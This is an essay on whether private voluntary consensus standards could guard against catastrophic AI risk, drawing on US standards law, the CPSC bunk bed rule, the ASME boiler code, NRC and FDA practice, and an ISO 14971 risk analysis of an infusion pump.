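# Can Voluntary Consensus Standards Protect Against Catastrophic AI Risk?

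## What voluntary consensus standards are and how federal law relies on them

A voluntary consensus standard is a technical standard that a private body writes through an open process, in which the people affected reach general agreement. Such standards cover things like electrical wiring, the thickness of boiler plates and the gap beside a child's mattress. Following one is optional unless a law, a contract or a customer requires it. US federal agencies nonetheless rely on these standards, both because the law directs them to and out of habit, and standards bodies have now opened projects on the most capable AI systems. If private standards protect people from faulty pacemakers and fires, can they also protect people from catastrophic AI risk, the risk that such systems cause mass casualties or comparable damage?

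The definition that federal agencies use comes from Circular A-119, a policy document of the White House Office of Management and Budget. In the current revision, OMB (2016) identifies a voluntary consensus standards body by five attributes of its process:

- Openness: interested parties can take part on non-discriminatory terms, and the procedures are transparent.
- Balance: a broad range of parties has meaningful involvement, and no single interest dominates the decisions.
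- Due process: the body publishes its procedures, gives notice of meetings, allows time to review drafts and resolves conflicting views impartially.
- Appeals: an impartial process exists for complaints about procedure.
- Consensus: the participants reach general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after fair consideration of comments and objections.

All five concern procedure, so a committee can satisfy every one and still publish a standard that leaves a hazard in place. For that reason, OMB asks agencies to judge separately how much protection a standard provides.

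Balance is the hardest of the five to verify. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that accredits US standards bodies but writes no standards itself, publishes the rules that most of them follow. Under those rules, the traditional criterion for a safety standard is that no single interest category should hold more than a third of the committee's seats (ANSI, 2025). But nobody has to test for dominance unless an interested party alleges it in writing. ANSI (2026) confirmed in February that the same rules remain in effect. ASTM International, a large standards body formerly called the American Society for Testing and Materials, sorts its voting members into producers, users, consumers and general interest, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

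### From proposal to published standard

ASTM's standard for bunk beds, F1427, began with a letter from the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for household products. In August 1988 the CPSC asked the furniture manufacturers' trade association to take its in-house safety guidelines to a standards organization and to provide a plan for certifying beds. The association answered that certification would follow once ASTM had published a standard. ASTM published it in October 1992, four years after the request, as the CPSC recounted in the Federal Register (1999).

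The stages in between are much the same for any ASTM document. Under ASTM's *Balloting Sequence and Requirements* (2022), someone identifies a need, ASTM registers a work item, and a task group forms to write the draft. Non-members may join the task group, which takes no official votes. A new standard must then go through at least one subcommittee ballot before going to the main committee and the whole ASTM membership, a sequence that ASTM's *Balloting and Handling Negative Votes* (2026) also describes. Finally, a Committee on Standards checks that the committee followed the rules when it dealt with negative votes, but does not review the engineering.

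Negative votes cause much of the delay. The committee must either satisfy the objector or find the objection unpersuasive. ASTM's composites committee rarely finds an objection unpersuasive, according to CompositesWorld's *Development of ASTM standards for composites*, an insider's account. Standards there commonly go through two or three ballots, and the work often takes several years. ASTM's regulations also require adequate notice, records of each draft, careful attention to minority opinions and an appeals procedure open to all interests.

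A body that wants ANSI to approve its document as an American National Standard announces the project in ANSI's bulletin (ANSI, 2026) and later invites anyone to comment on the draft.

Once published, a standard enters a cycle of review, even in a field that changes slowly. On July 25, 2024, ASTM opened the five-year review of E220-19, a method for calibrating thermocouples, a common type of temperature sensor (ASTM, 2024). The revision went to a subcommittee ballot in 2025 and drew negative votes, which members had to resolve. The bunk bed standard has gone through the same cycle, with new editions in 1996 and 2013. CPSC staff assessed the 2013 edition in the agency's *Petition for Change to Bunk Bed Standard*.

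Committee members are mostly volunteers whose employers cover their time and travel. This favors companies with a product at stake, since consumer groups and academics often have no such employer. Some standards bodies pay for consumer members, but ANSI does not require this (ANSI, 2025). ANSI has run a Consumer Participation Fund since May 2022, with ASTM among the founding contributors. If an outside organization pays for a member who sits as an individual, ANSI's rules entitle anyone who asks to know the sponsor's name. A cap on seats can do little about unequal attendance, such as when a company sends an engineer to every meeting and a charity can send someone to only one.

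### The 1995 Act and the exception it leaves

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 turned an existing executive policy into a statutory duty. Section 12(d) requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policy objectives. Agencies must also consult those bodies and, when it serves the public interest and their budgets allow, help draft the standards. To make this possible, Congress exempted standards work from the usual limits on spending public money on employees' membership fees and meeting costs.

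An agency may depart from the duty where compliance would be "inconsistent with applicable law or otherwise impractical", but its head must then send OMB an explanation. OMB reads "impractical" broadly, to cover a private standard that would be infeasible, inadequate, inefficient or less useful than another. Agencies also keep their full authority to decide what level of risk is acceptable. An agency that finds a private standard too weak can therefore write its own, provided it explains the decision to OMB.

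If no suitable private standard exists, the agency can write a standard itself, use one from outside the consensus process, or ask a qualified body to develop one. OMB kept this flexibility partly because many commenters wanted agencies to be able to use private standards for emerging technologies even when the developers had not followed the traditional process exactly.

Agencies seldom report using the exception. In fiscal 2024, they used 83 government-unique standards, which the government develops for its own use, in place of private ones, according to *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (Reczek, 2025). Of the 23 agencies that reported, two added one each that year and none withdrew any. CPSC staff alone worked on voluntary standards for 88 products, product areas or hazards.

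The figure of 83 is a rough guide to how often agencies turn down an available private standard. It leaves out the Defense Department and NASA, which report by category, and it relies on agencies' own counts. The CPSC's entry, for example, gives a total of zero but lists three. Agencies also need not list a government standard where no similar private one exists, so the figure does not measure how much of federal regulation private bodies write.

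### How a voluntary standard gains force

A standard that binds nobody on publication can acquire force by several routes:

- Incorporation by reference: an agency cites the standard in a regulation and so makes it law, as the workplace safety regulator OSHA did with the National Electrical Code, an example that StandardsPortal gives.
- Recognition: a regulator accepts conformity with a standard as evidence that a product meets a legal requirement, which is how the Food and Drug Administration treats many medical device standards.
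- State adoption: a state or city enacts a model code, a privately written set of building or fire rules.
- Procurement: a government buyer writes the standard into a contract, and the supplier must meet it to be paid.
- Evidence of due care: in negligence suits, courts commonly let a jury weigh whether the defendant followed the industry's standard, though compliance does not settle the matter.

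The last of these is limited because an industry's shared practice can itself fall short of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for going to sea without working radios, even though most of the industry did the same.

Incorporation by reference gives a standard the most direct legal force, but it also tends to leave the law out of date. The regulation cites a particular edition, so when the standards body revises the standard, the law doesn't change until the agency amends the regulation. OMB asks agencies to review each incorporated standard every three to five years, or sooner if safety or technical change makes it urgent. An agency can make an uncontroversial update through a direct final rule, but it has to propose other updates and take comments. The law is therefore delayed while the committee revises the standard and again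 while the agency amends the regulation.

Whether or not they are legally binding, standards also differ in what they require of a company and who checks compliance. A performance standard sets a measurable result and leaves the method to the company. OMB tells agencies to prefer this type where feasible. A prescriptive standard specifies the design or materials. A process standard requires certain procedures, such as a documented risk review, but not a particular result. The 1995 Act covers process standards because its definition of a technical standard includes "related management systems practices."

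Conformity assessment means showing that a product or organization meets a standard. It includes a supplier's own declaration, testing, inspection, and certification by an outside body, as well as accreditation of those who do the checking. OMB takes no general position on which method is best and leaves the choice to each agency. As a result, two industries can follow equally strict standards but give the public very different grounds for confidence that they comply.

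### Why the CPSC overrode the bunk bed standard

Congress requires the CPSC to defer to voluntary standards more than other agencies must. The U.S. Code's *Consumer product safety standards* section, in language dating from 1981, requires the agency to rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing a rule if compliance would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk and if substantial compliance is likely. The agency must then end any rulemaking it has already begun. A related provision limits this duty to standards that their developers have given final approval, so an industry cannot stop a federal rule by promising to write a standard later.

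The commissioners who voted for a rule believed that bunk beds met neither condition. Young children were dying when they became wedged between the bed and a wall, or slipped through an opening wide enough for the torso but not the head. In its *Safety Standard for Bunk Beds* (1999), the CPSC counted 57 reported entrapment deaths between January 1990 and August 1999. All but two of the victims were aged three or younger. The staff reviewed each death and concluded that beds built to the 1996 edition of ASTM's standard could have prevented 39 of them, and beds built to the federal rule could have prevented 42.

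The difference of three came from beds that conformed to the ASTM standard. The standard allowed a gap of up to 15 inches at each end of both guardrails, and two children slipped through such gaps and became wedged against the wall. A third child's head got caught in an opening in the end of the bed, above the area that the ASTM test covered. The federal rule therefore required a continuous guardrail on the wall side and extended the test for torso-sized openings up to the base of the upper bunk. It also covered somewhat lower beds and added a test for neck entrapment.

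The neck test shows how a performance standard gets its numbers. CPSC staff took the neck breadth of a small two-year-old, 2.5 inches, and subtracted 0.62 inches for the compression of tissue, which left 1.88 inches. A child cannot push its neck sideways into an opening narrower than that. For V-shaped openings, staff chose a limit of 75 degrees because an 11-month-old had died in a baby gate with an angle of 71 degrees. ASTM's working group preferred 55 degrees, the figure in its playground standard, and nobody had reported a neck entrapment on playground equipment built to that standard. The CPSC replied that adults almost always watch children under two at a playground, whereas children in bunk beds sleep unsupervised.

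The other dispute was over compliance. The staff estimated that the share of new beds already meeting the ASTM standard could be 90% or higher. The CPSC declined to fix any percentage as "substantial" and argued that tolerance for noncompliance should depend on the "magnitude and manageability of the hazard". Here the hazard was that small children could die during ordinary use of the beds. If 10% of new beds did not conform, that meant perhaps 50,000 beds a year, many of which would stay in use for 20 years. Since 1994 the agency had taken part in recalls of more than 630,000 beds and bed kits from 48 firms. After each round of recalls, its staff believed that every known manufacturer complied, but they later found more manufacturers.

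In December, the CPSC (1999) announced that its commissioners had approved the rule by two votes to one. The agency's figures supported the case against relying on voluntary compliance more strongly than the case against ASTM's text. The rule's stricter text was needed to prevent only three of the 42 preventable deaths in almost ten years. The other 39 happened in beds that did not meet the existing standard, some of which may well have been older than it.

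The prospect of a federal rule also seems to have influenced the committee. In 1999 the ASTM subcommittee approved changes that would have closed much of the gap, including a nearly continuous guardrail, but it had not sent them to a full ballot when the CPSC acted. The agency took just under two years from its first notice to the final rule, half the time from the 1988 letter to ASTM's first edition, although the federal staff could start from ASTM's finished text.

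The CPSC's reasoning bears on AI in two opposing ways. The agency was willing to be more lenient when a few stable manufacturers make a product that requires specialized skill and heavy investment, which describes the leading AI developers far better than carpenters. But it was strictest about the most severe harms. If a noncompliance rate of one in ten was too high for a hazard that killed about ten children a year, even one noncompliant developer might be too many for a hazard that could kill thousands at once.

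Congress has set different rules for some other products. In 1990 it made a private standard for automatic garage door openers mandatory and provided that later revisions to the entrapment requirements would become part of the federal rule unless the CPSC objected within 30 days. In 2008 it did much the same for child-resistant gasoline containers, giving the CPSC 60 days to object. This removes most of the agency's delay and also lets a private body change the law unless the CPSC objects. For cribs and other durable infant products, Congress reversed the presumption in 2008 by requiring the CPSC to issue mandatory standards that match or exceed the voluntary ones.

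### Paywalls and the copyright dispute

People may have to pay to read a standard even after it has become law. Under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency can cite outside material in a regulation without printing it if the material is reasonably available to those it affects. OMB left the meaning of "reasonably available" to the Office of the Federal Register, whose 2014 rule requires agencies to summarize the material and explain how to obtain it, but does not require free access. Standards bodies hold the copyright in their documents, and many fund their work by selling them. PolicyRisk's *OMB Circular A-119* (2026) puts the price of some mandatory standards at hundreds or thousands of dollars, although many bodies now offer a free read-only version online.

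Courts have expanded public access to standards incorporated into law without abolishing their copyright. In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress* (2002), a federal appeals court held that a man could post the building codes of two Texas towns online, because a model code enters the public domain as law once a town enacts it. In 2013 ASTM and two other standards bodies sued Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that had posted incorporated standards online. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled in 2023 that this noncommercial posting was fair use. The standards bodies can still sell their documents, and the ruling did not require them to provide free copies.

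The dispute matters for safety because outsiders cannot easily challenge a threshold they cannot read. The argument over 55 and 75 degrees took place in a federal notice that anyone could read.

### Rare severe hazards and the four questions

The CPSC based its bunk bed rule on a record of 57 deaths and 65 near-misses in which a child became trapped and survived, and it could measure each design against those accidents. When a hazard's worst outcome is very severe but rare, engineers have few or no past events to learn from.

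Catastrophic AI risk is a hazard of this type. It concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the agents built on them. It could arise through misuse, when people use a system to cause mass harm, or through loss of human control over the system. A standards committee would have to set its limits before a series of catastrophes occurred, relying on near-misses, experiments and argument, and its members would probably disagree about all three.

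Boilers, medical devices, buildings, the power grid, offshore drilling and cybersecurity have each relied on private standards, and some of these fields have faced hazards well beyond anything in a bedroom. Four questions make their records comparable with one another and with the current efforts on AI:

1. Who writes the standards?
2. How fast do the standards change?
3. Who enforces them, and by what means?
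4. How well do they work against hazards that are rare and severe?

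## How private boiler rules became law

Steam boilers are the strongest historical case for using private standards against a deadly hazard. A society of engineers wrote the rules, nearly every state made them law, and explosions, which had been common, became rare.

The deadliest American boiler accident came in April 1865, when three of the four boilers on the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* exploded and more than 1,500 people died. Nobody established the cause, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Most explosions were far smaller and happened in mills and factories. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company recorded 170 explosions in the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. Woodworking mills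 had 47 of them. The engineering handbook *Steam* lists 198 explosions in 1887, which killed or badly wounded 652 people, and adds that many others probably went unrecorded.

The country had some 100,000 boilers in service by 1890, and roughly one in 500 exploded each year. Owners were also running them at higher pressure. A typical engine used steam at 30 pounds per square inch (psi) in 1850 and at 80 psi in 1890.

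Inspection began decades before any national code. Hartford insured the boilers it examined, which gave it a financial reason to find defects. In January 1871 its inspectors examined 1,030 boilers and found 431 defects, 163 of them dangerous, according to Scientific American's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company*. By January 1890 a single table in *The Locomotive*, the insurer's journal, listed 8,746 defects, 681 of them dangerous. They included overloaded safety valves and missing pressure gauges. Engineers could therefore learn from many more problems than the ones that killed people.

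Insurers could inspect only the boilers of owners who bought insurance. In 1869, Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* called for a law requiring systematic inspection and allowing summary action against owners who refused to comply. Massachusetts passed such a law almost 40 years later.

### Brockton and the Massachusetts rules

In March 1905, the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, temporarily put an old boiler back into service. It exploded, flew up through three floors and the roof, and knocked over a water tower, whose full tank smashed back into the building. The factory collapsed and 58 people died. J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) quotes a manager at Hartford Steam Boiler who saw no sign of carelessness and blamed "a defect that was impossible to discover".

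If the manager was right, better design rules might have saved the factory, but more inspections of the same kind would not have. For instance, cracks could grow unseen where two riveted plates overlapped. The first ASME code required the plates on larger boilers to meet edge to edge instead, under covering straps.

Massachusetts responded to the disaster by creating a Board of Boiler Rules and passing a law on the operation and inspection of steam boilers. Manufacturers objected to "needless government interference", and ASME helped overcome their opposition, according to J.F. Ahern. The first rules, three pages long, limited steam pressure (to 25 psi in cast-iron boilers) and covered details such as plugs and rivets. ASME says it assembled the five-person board, but the board is a state body and still issues the state's boiler regulations.

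Explosions continued in Massachusetts under the new rules. In December 1910 a second-hand boiler exploded at an ice company in Pittsfield, killing 17 people. A state inspector had approved it that year for 70 psi, but a faulty gauge hid the true pressure from its operators.

### The 1914 code

Manufacturers that sold boilers across the country had reason to want one set of rules instead of a different set in each state. In 1911, ASME's president, Edward Meier, proposed a national code. Invention & Technology notes that he also ran a boiler company and was active in the manufacturers' trade association. The code committee's chair, John Stevens, was a consulting engineer who had served on the Massachusetts board, so the private code drew a good deal from the state's public one.

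Many in the industry fought ASME's boiler code. Some manufacturers opposed any limit on steam pressure, and several railroad managers wanted separate inspection requirements. John Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, protested against state control of boiler design and accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. ASME nonetheless finished the 1914 edition and published it in 1915 as a book of 114 small pages.

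ASME was 34 years old when it produced its first boiler code, though it had considered uniform boiler tests as early as 1885. If 1880 was a typical year, boiler explosions killed nearly 9,000 Americans in those 34 years.

### From the drawing to the boiler room

The code's central design rule is simple enough to work through. Steam pressure pushes the two halves of a cylindrical shell apart, and the strength of the wall holds them together. The shell bursts at a pressure of about S × t / R, where S is the tensile strength of the steel, t is the thickness of the plate and R is the inside radius. A riveted joint is weaker than solid plate, so the code multiplied this figure by the joint's efficiency, E. It then divided by a safety factor, F:

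Maximum working pressure = (S × t × E) / (R × F)

For new boilers, the 1914 edition set the safety factor, F, at five. A shell with a 36-inch radius, made of half-inch plate with a strength of 55,000 psi and a joint 85% as strong as the plate, should burst at about 650 psi. The code would let its owner run it at 130 psi. This margin allowed for flawed steel, some corrosion and mistakes in the workshop, without requiring the designer to predict each one.

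Several people then had to agree before anyone could use the boiler:

1. The manufacturer obtained ASME's authorization to stamp the society's mark on its products.
2. An inspector from outside the company checked the boiler during construction and signed the paperwork that went with the stamp.
3. The state, which had written the code into its law, accepted the stamped boiler for installation.
4. An inspector from the state or the insurer returned at regular intervals to examine the boiler in use.

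State officials founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors in 1919. It gives inspectors a common examination, so officials in one state can trust an inspection done in another. According to the National Board's own history, founder C. O. Myers described the aim as "one code, one inspector, and one stamp" and called the organization the enforcement body of ASME's code committee.

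Much of this arrangement survives. The Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules' draft regulations, *522 CMR*, define an authorized inspector as an insurance company employee who holds both a state certificate of competency and a National Board commission. State law requires an external inspection of many hot water heating boilers every year and an internal one at least every three years where the boiler's construction allows it, according to Justia's *2021 Massachusetts General Laws* (2021).

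An insurer has a reason to inspect boilers carefully, because it pays if one that its own inspector passed explodes. This incentive is imperfect, since the insurer pays only up to the limits of the policy and also wants to keep its customers. The state's requirements set a minimum that owners and insurers cannot agree to waive.

States update their rules at different speeds. The Rhode Island Department of Labor and Training's *Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspection* (2025) adopts the 2025 edition of the code, while the Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules' *522 CMR 2.00* adopts the 2019 edition for power boilers. A six-year delay may do little harm for a mature technology.

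### How much credit the code deserves

Explosions on the scale of the 1880s no longer happen in the United States, even though large modern boilers run at far higher pressures. It is hard to establish how much of this is due to the code. In a history from the early 2000s, ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to the code "outstanding" but gives no accident rate for the years before or after 1914.

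Other changes also made boilers safer. Steelmakers learned to produce more uniform plate, and welded seams replaced riveted ones. Insurers had been finding dangerous defects for more than 40 years before the code existed. Factories began to buy electricity instead of making their own steam, and railroads switched to diesel, so fewer people worked near a boiler.

These causes overlap. The code specified which steel and joints a manufacturer could use, and the insurers' inspectors enforced it. The decline of steam is easier to separate, because it would reduce the number of explosions but not the rate per boiler. Comparing explosion rates in states that adopted the code early and late would be an even better test. Without such figures, the record supports the claim that the code, stamp, insurers and state law together reduced explosions much better than it supports the claim that the written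 standard did so alone.

### The same code in nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also applies parts of ASME's boiler code to nuclear plants. Its regulation 10 CFR 50.55a incorporates them by reference, with conditions of its own. Nuclear plants pose a hazard much closer to catastrophic AI risk than boilers do, because a serious reactor accident is rare and could harm people over a wide area.

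The NRC's engineers sit on ASME's committees, where they argue over new provisions. They then review the published edition with other staff, and the agency's managers decide what to accept. The NRC restricts or rejects any provision about which it has a significant concern. A 1999 instruction from the commissioners requires the staff to identify every part of a standard that the agency does not adopt and to justify each omission.

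The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Approval of the 2023 Edition of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers* (2026), a proposed rule from February, would keep several limits on using mechanical clamps to repair pipes, including a ban on clamping pipes that form part of the containment boundary. ASME had dropped these limits, partly because the NRC had approved such repairs in individual cases. The NRC reasoned that a clamp might be safe in one place, but that unlimited use on many joints could weaken a whole system. It also wanted to keep clamps off larger pipes carrying hot or high-pressure fluid, where a failure could interfere with shutting down the reactor.

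The agency is dropping some of its other objections. Since 2002 it had refused to let certain testing personnel recertify every five years instead of every three. The NRC now proposes to accept the longer interval, after ASME presented evidence in 2024 that other training kept their skills up. On underwater welding, ASME changed its own text to satisfy the NRC's conditions, so the agency no longer needs those conditions for the new edition.

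This review takes time. ASME publishes a new edition every two years. The NRC adopted the 2021 edition in August 2024 and proposed adopting the 2023 edition in February 2026, after the 2025 edition was due. To speed up the process, the agency now uses a direct final rule to approve uncontroversial alternatives to the code. In July 2026 it also proposed letting plants request alternatives to more of the regulation's requirements, as Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes.

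Nuclear plants are weak evidence that a private standard can control a rare, severe hazard on its own. The code covers the strength and inspection of components, but protection also depends on federal licensing, NRC inspectors and the industry's peer-review body. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The reactor's core partly melted even though its pressure vessel held.

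### ASME v. Hydrolevel

The boiler code's influence also made it useful against a competitor. For decades McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for low-water fuel cutoffs, which stop a boiler's fuel supply before the water falls dangerously low. In the mid-1960s a small company called Hydrolevel entered the market with a cutoff that included a time delay. Early in 1971 Hydrolevel won Brooklyn Union Gas as a customer, which had bought McDonnell & Miller's product for several years.

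John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for heating boilers. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for Hartford Steam Boiler. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and they worded it to get a negative answer.

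A McDonnell & Miller executive sent the letter, and ASME's staff forwarded it to Hardin as subcommittee chairman. Hardin could answer without consulting the other members as long as he treated the reply as unofficial. He wrote that a time delay would leave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it on the society's stationery.

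The reasoning was wrong. The code required the device to cut off the fuel by the time the water reached the lowest visible part of the gauge glass, and a cutoff with a delay could do that if the installer placed it high enough. But McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the letter to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

Hydrolevel learned of the letter from a former customer and demanded a correction in March 1972. By the time the subcommittee considered the complaint, James had become its chairman. In its June reply, ASME conceded that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also confirmed the intent of the first letter and ended with a warning that James had suggested. Customers continued to resist the product. After the *Wall Street Journal* wrote about the dispute in 1974, an ASME committee investigated and concluded that all the society's officials had acted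 properly. The committee never discovered that James had helped draft the original letter. His role came out in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee in 1975.

Hydrolevel sued that year and sold its assets for salvage before the trial. Hartford and McDonnell & Miller's parent company, ITT, settled, which left ASME as the only defendant. In 1982 the Supreme Court upheld the verdict against ASME by six votes to three. Five of the six held that a standards body is liable when its agents violate antitrust law with apparent authority, meaning that outsiders would reasonably believe the agents were acting for the organization. The body is liable even if the agents meant only to help their employers.

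ASME had argued that it should be liable only if it had ratified what its agents did. Justice Blackmun replied for the majority that this rule would reward a standards body for not looking into its members' conduct. He wrote that only ASME could take systematic steps to prevent such abuse, and that the threat of triple damages would encourage it to do so. He described the society as "in reality an extra-governmental agency", a phrase from an earlier case.

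Justice Powell wrote in dissent that the ruling exposed nonprofit bodies to potentially crippling damages for the acts of disloyal volunteers. The case arose from a fraudulent answer to one of the 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries ASME received each year about the boiler code alone. The majority left some protection in place by not ruling on good-faith interpretations that had reasonable support on safety grounds.

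The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti Competitive Behavior the Hydrolevel Case* (2011) treats the case as a lesson about conflicts of interest. It defends industry's place on standards committees as long as interests are balanced and disclosed. But balance would not have been enough here, because the rules let one member interpret the code without a vote. Any organization that sets standards for a few large competitors has to control who interprets them as well as who writes them.

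### Why boilers suited private standards

With close to 200 boiler explosions a year and thousands of recorded defects, engineers could see which designs and operating practices were dangerous and whether a new rule helped. Each accident was also limited in extent. The Brockton explosion was a disaster for one factory, and the country could change its rules before the next disaster.

The physics was well understood too. *Steam* repeats an estimate by Robert Thurston, ASME's first president, that a plain cylindrical boiler at 100 psi stored enough energy to throw itself more than three and a half miles into the air. Engineers could calculate the pressure at which a shell would burst and set the limit well below it. They could also test a boiler by filling it with cold water under pressure. Water stores much less energy than steam, so a weak boiler would usually leak or crack instead of exploding.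 Developers of frontier AI have no comparable formula for a safe margin, and a test for dangerous behavior cannot always reproduce the conditions that would cause it.

Finally, the inspector could refuse to approve a boiler. Without the inspector's signature, a manufacturer could not properly stamp a new boiler, and an owner whose boiler failed a later inspection could lose its insurance or the state's permission to run it. The inspector worked for neither the manufacturer nor the owner, and could examine the boiler instead of relying on their account of it.

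## Medical devices and the standards the FDA recognizes

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medical device off the market, much as a boiler inspector could refuse to approve a boiler. The agency relies on private standards for much of the evidence behind that decision. In 2025 its device center regulated 264,670 devices and oversaw 25,530 manufacturing firms, according to the FDA's *CDRH Annual Report 2025* (2025). That is far too many devices for the agency to write detailed rules for each one.

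The FDA reviews riskier devices more closely. Many simple devices need no review before they go on sale. Most others go through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The riskiest devices, such as implanted defibrillators, need full approval, which usually involves clinical trials. Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids into the body at a set rate, have generally gone through 510(k).

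### What a declaration of conformity replaces

Section 514(c) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 1997, directs the FDA to recognize all or part of an appropriate standard from an established standards body. Under the U.S. Code's *Performance standards* section, anyone may ask the agency to recognize a standard, and the agency has 60 days to decide and explain its reasons in public. If the agency recognizes only part of a standard, it lists the clauses it leaves out, according to the FDA's *Recognition and Withdrawal of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2020).

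A manufacturer can then submit a declaration of conformity, a signed statement that its device meets the recognized standard. The FDA must accept the declaration unless the supporting data fail to show conformity or the standard does not apply to the device. The agency can ask for those data at any time, and the manufacturer must keep them for two years after the FDA classifies or approves the device, or for the device's expected design life if that is longer.

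A declaration of conformity saves more paperwork when the standard is more precise. The FDA's *Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018) explains that if a standard sets both a test and a pass mark, reviewers should generally not ask for the results. If it sets a test but no pass mark, the manufacturer has to summarize the results and explain how it judged them. If it sets neither, the manufacturer has to submit a complete test report. The guidance names ISO 14971, the risk management standard, as too general for a declaration alone.

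Even a valid declaration usually covers only part of a submission. A device may raise questions that no recognized standard addresses, and the FDA may want animal or clinical studies. A manufacturer can also choose not to use the standard and submit other evidence instead. But a manufacturer that files a false declaration breaks the law, and its device legally counts as adulterated. This matters because a manufacturer may base its declaration on tests it ran itself.

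Recognition is faster than incorporation by reference because it does not require the FDA to amend a regulation, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must do so for each new edition of the boiler code. ISO published the third edition of ISO 14971 in December 2019, and the FDA recognized it the same month, according to Mezher (2020), *FDA Recognizes New Version of ISO 14971*. Manufacturers get longer to switch. The FDA accepted declarations of conformity to the previous edition until December 2022, according to BioWorld's *FDA adopts revised version of ISO 14971, offers grace period*.

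Devices already on the market can stay there when a standard changes. They can still serve as the comparison for a new 510(k) submission, but the new device cannot rely on a declaration of conformity to the standard's withdrawn edition.

### How many standards, and who writes them

The FDA recognizes somewhere between 1,500 and 1,900 standards. The law firm Epstein Becker Green found 1,671 in the agency's database on September 20, 2024, but 1,552 on October 10 (*Unpacking Averages CDRH Recognition of Consensus Standards Appears to Overlook Software*). An April trade guide, *FDA Recognized Consensus Standards for Medical Devices* (Chen, 2026), puts the total at over 1,800 without showing a count.

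FDA staff sit on many of the committees as technical experts, and some lead committees, according to the FDA's *Division of Standards and Conformity Assessment*. They work alongside manufacturers' engineers, test laboratories, consultants and clinicians. For example, a physician and a Philips employee chaired the artificial intelligence committee of the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) while it wrote guidance on cybersecurity for devices that use machine learning. The committee chose a shorter type of document than usual because the issue was urgent, according to AAMI. AAMI released the guidance in 2025, and the FDA has since recognized it.

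Full standards change much more slowly. ISO 14971 first appeared in 2000, and later editions followed in 2007 and 2019. The FDA adds a delay of varying length. In an August notice, *Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997* (2026), the FDA recognized a five-month-old edition of a standard on the information that manufacturers supply with devices, and a standard for dialysis fluid that was more than two years old. Manufacturers may have been able to use either one somewhat earlier, since the FDA's online database can list a standard before the notice appears.

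Epstein Becker Green complained in 2024 that the FDA was putting too little effort into standards for digital health and AI. The August notice does little to address this, since 31 of its 35 first-time entries concern dentistry and only one concerns software. The February update was better. Its 31 additions included several new standards on cybersecurity in health software, according to In Compliance's *FDA Updates Recognized Standards List*.

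### ISO 14971 and one faulty key

ISO 14971 is a process standard, so it does not set a required level of safety for a product. Suppose a company makes an infusion pump whose keypad sometimes registers one press as two. A nurse enters 10 milliliters an hour, but the pump registers the zero twice and delivers 100. This example is invented, but the FDA has described real pumps with this fault, known as key bounce.

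The company first identifies the hazard, a drug flowing too fast, and traces how it could cause harm. With an opioid in the pump, a patient could stop breathing and die, so the company rates the severity at the top of its scale. It then estimates the probability. Suppose hospitals own 20,000 of these pumps and program each one 500 times a year. If the keypad adds a false zero once in every 100,000 times a pump is programmed, and one in 20 of the resulting overdoses is fatal, the company should expect five deaths a year.

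Next, the company compares this risk with its own criteria, which accept a fatal harm only if the chance is below one in 10 million each time the device is programmed. The fault's risk is five times that limit, so the company has to add controls. ISO 14971 ranks safer design first, then protective measures such as alarms, and warnings and training last. The company writes software that ignores a second signal from the same key within a fraction of a second, which removes 90% of the false zeros. It also programs a maximum dose for each drug, which stops 80% of the rest.

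| | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Programmings per year | 10 million | 10 million |
| False zeros per year | 100 | 10 |
| Overdoses that reach a patient | 100 | 2 |
| Expected deaths per year | 5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of death per programming | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 100 million |

Finally, the company verifies that the controls work and checks whether they create new dangers, such as a dose limit that blocks an emergency infusion. It also weighs the pump's overall remaining risk against the medical benefit. After the pump goes on sale, the company must keep collecting safety data, a requirement that the Johner Institute's *Third edition of ISO 14971* calls the most obvious change in the 2019 edition.

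The remaining risk is a tenth of the company's limit, so its file records the fault as acceptable. The company still expects the fault to kill someone about once every ten years, and its limit would have allowed one death a year. Accepting this risk can be reasonable, since patients would also die if hospitals had no pumps, but the decision is the company's. The standard requires manufacturers to judge remaining risks against defined criteria, as GMP Publishing's *FDA approves new ISO Standard 14971:2019 for medical devices* notes, but it does not say how strict those criteria must be.

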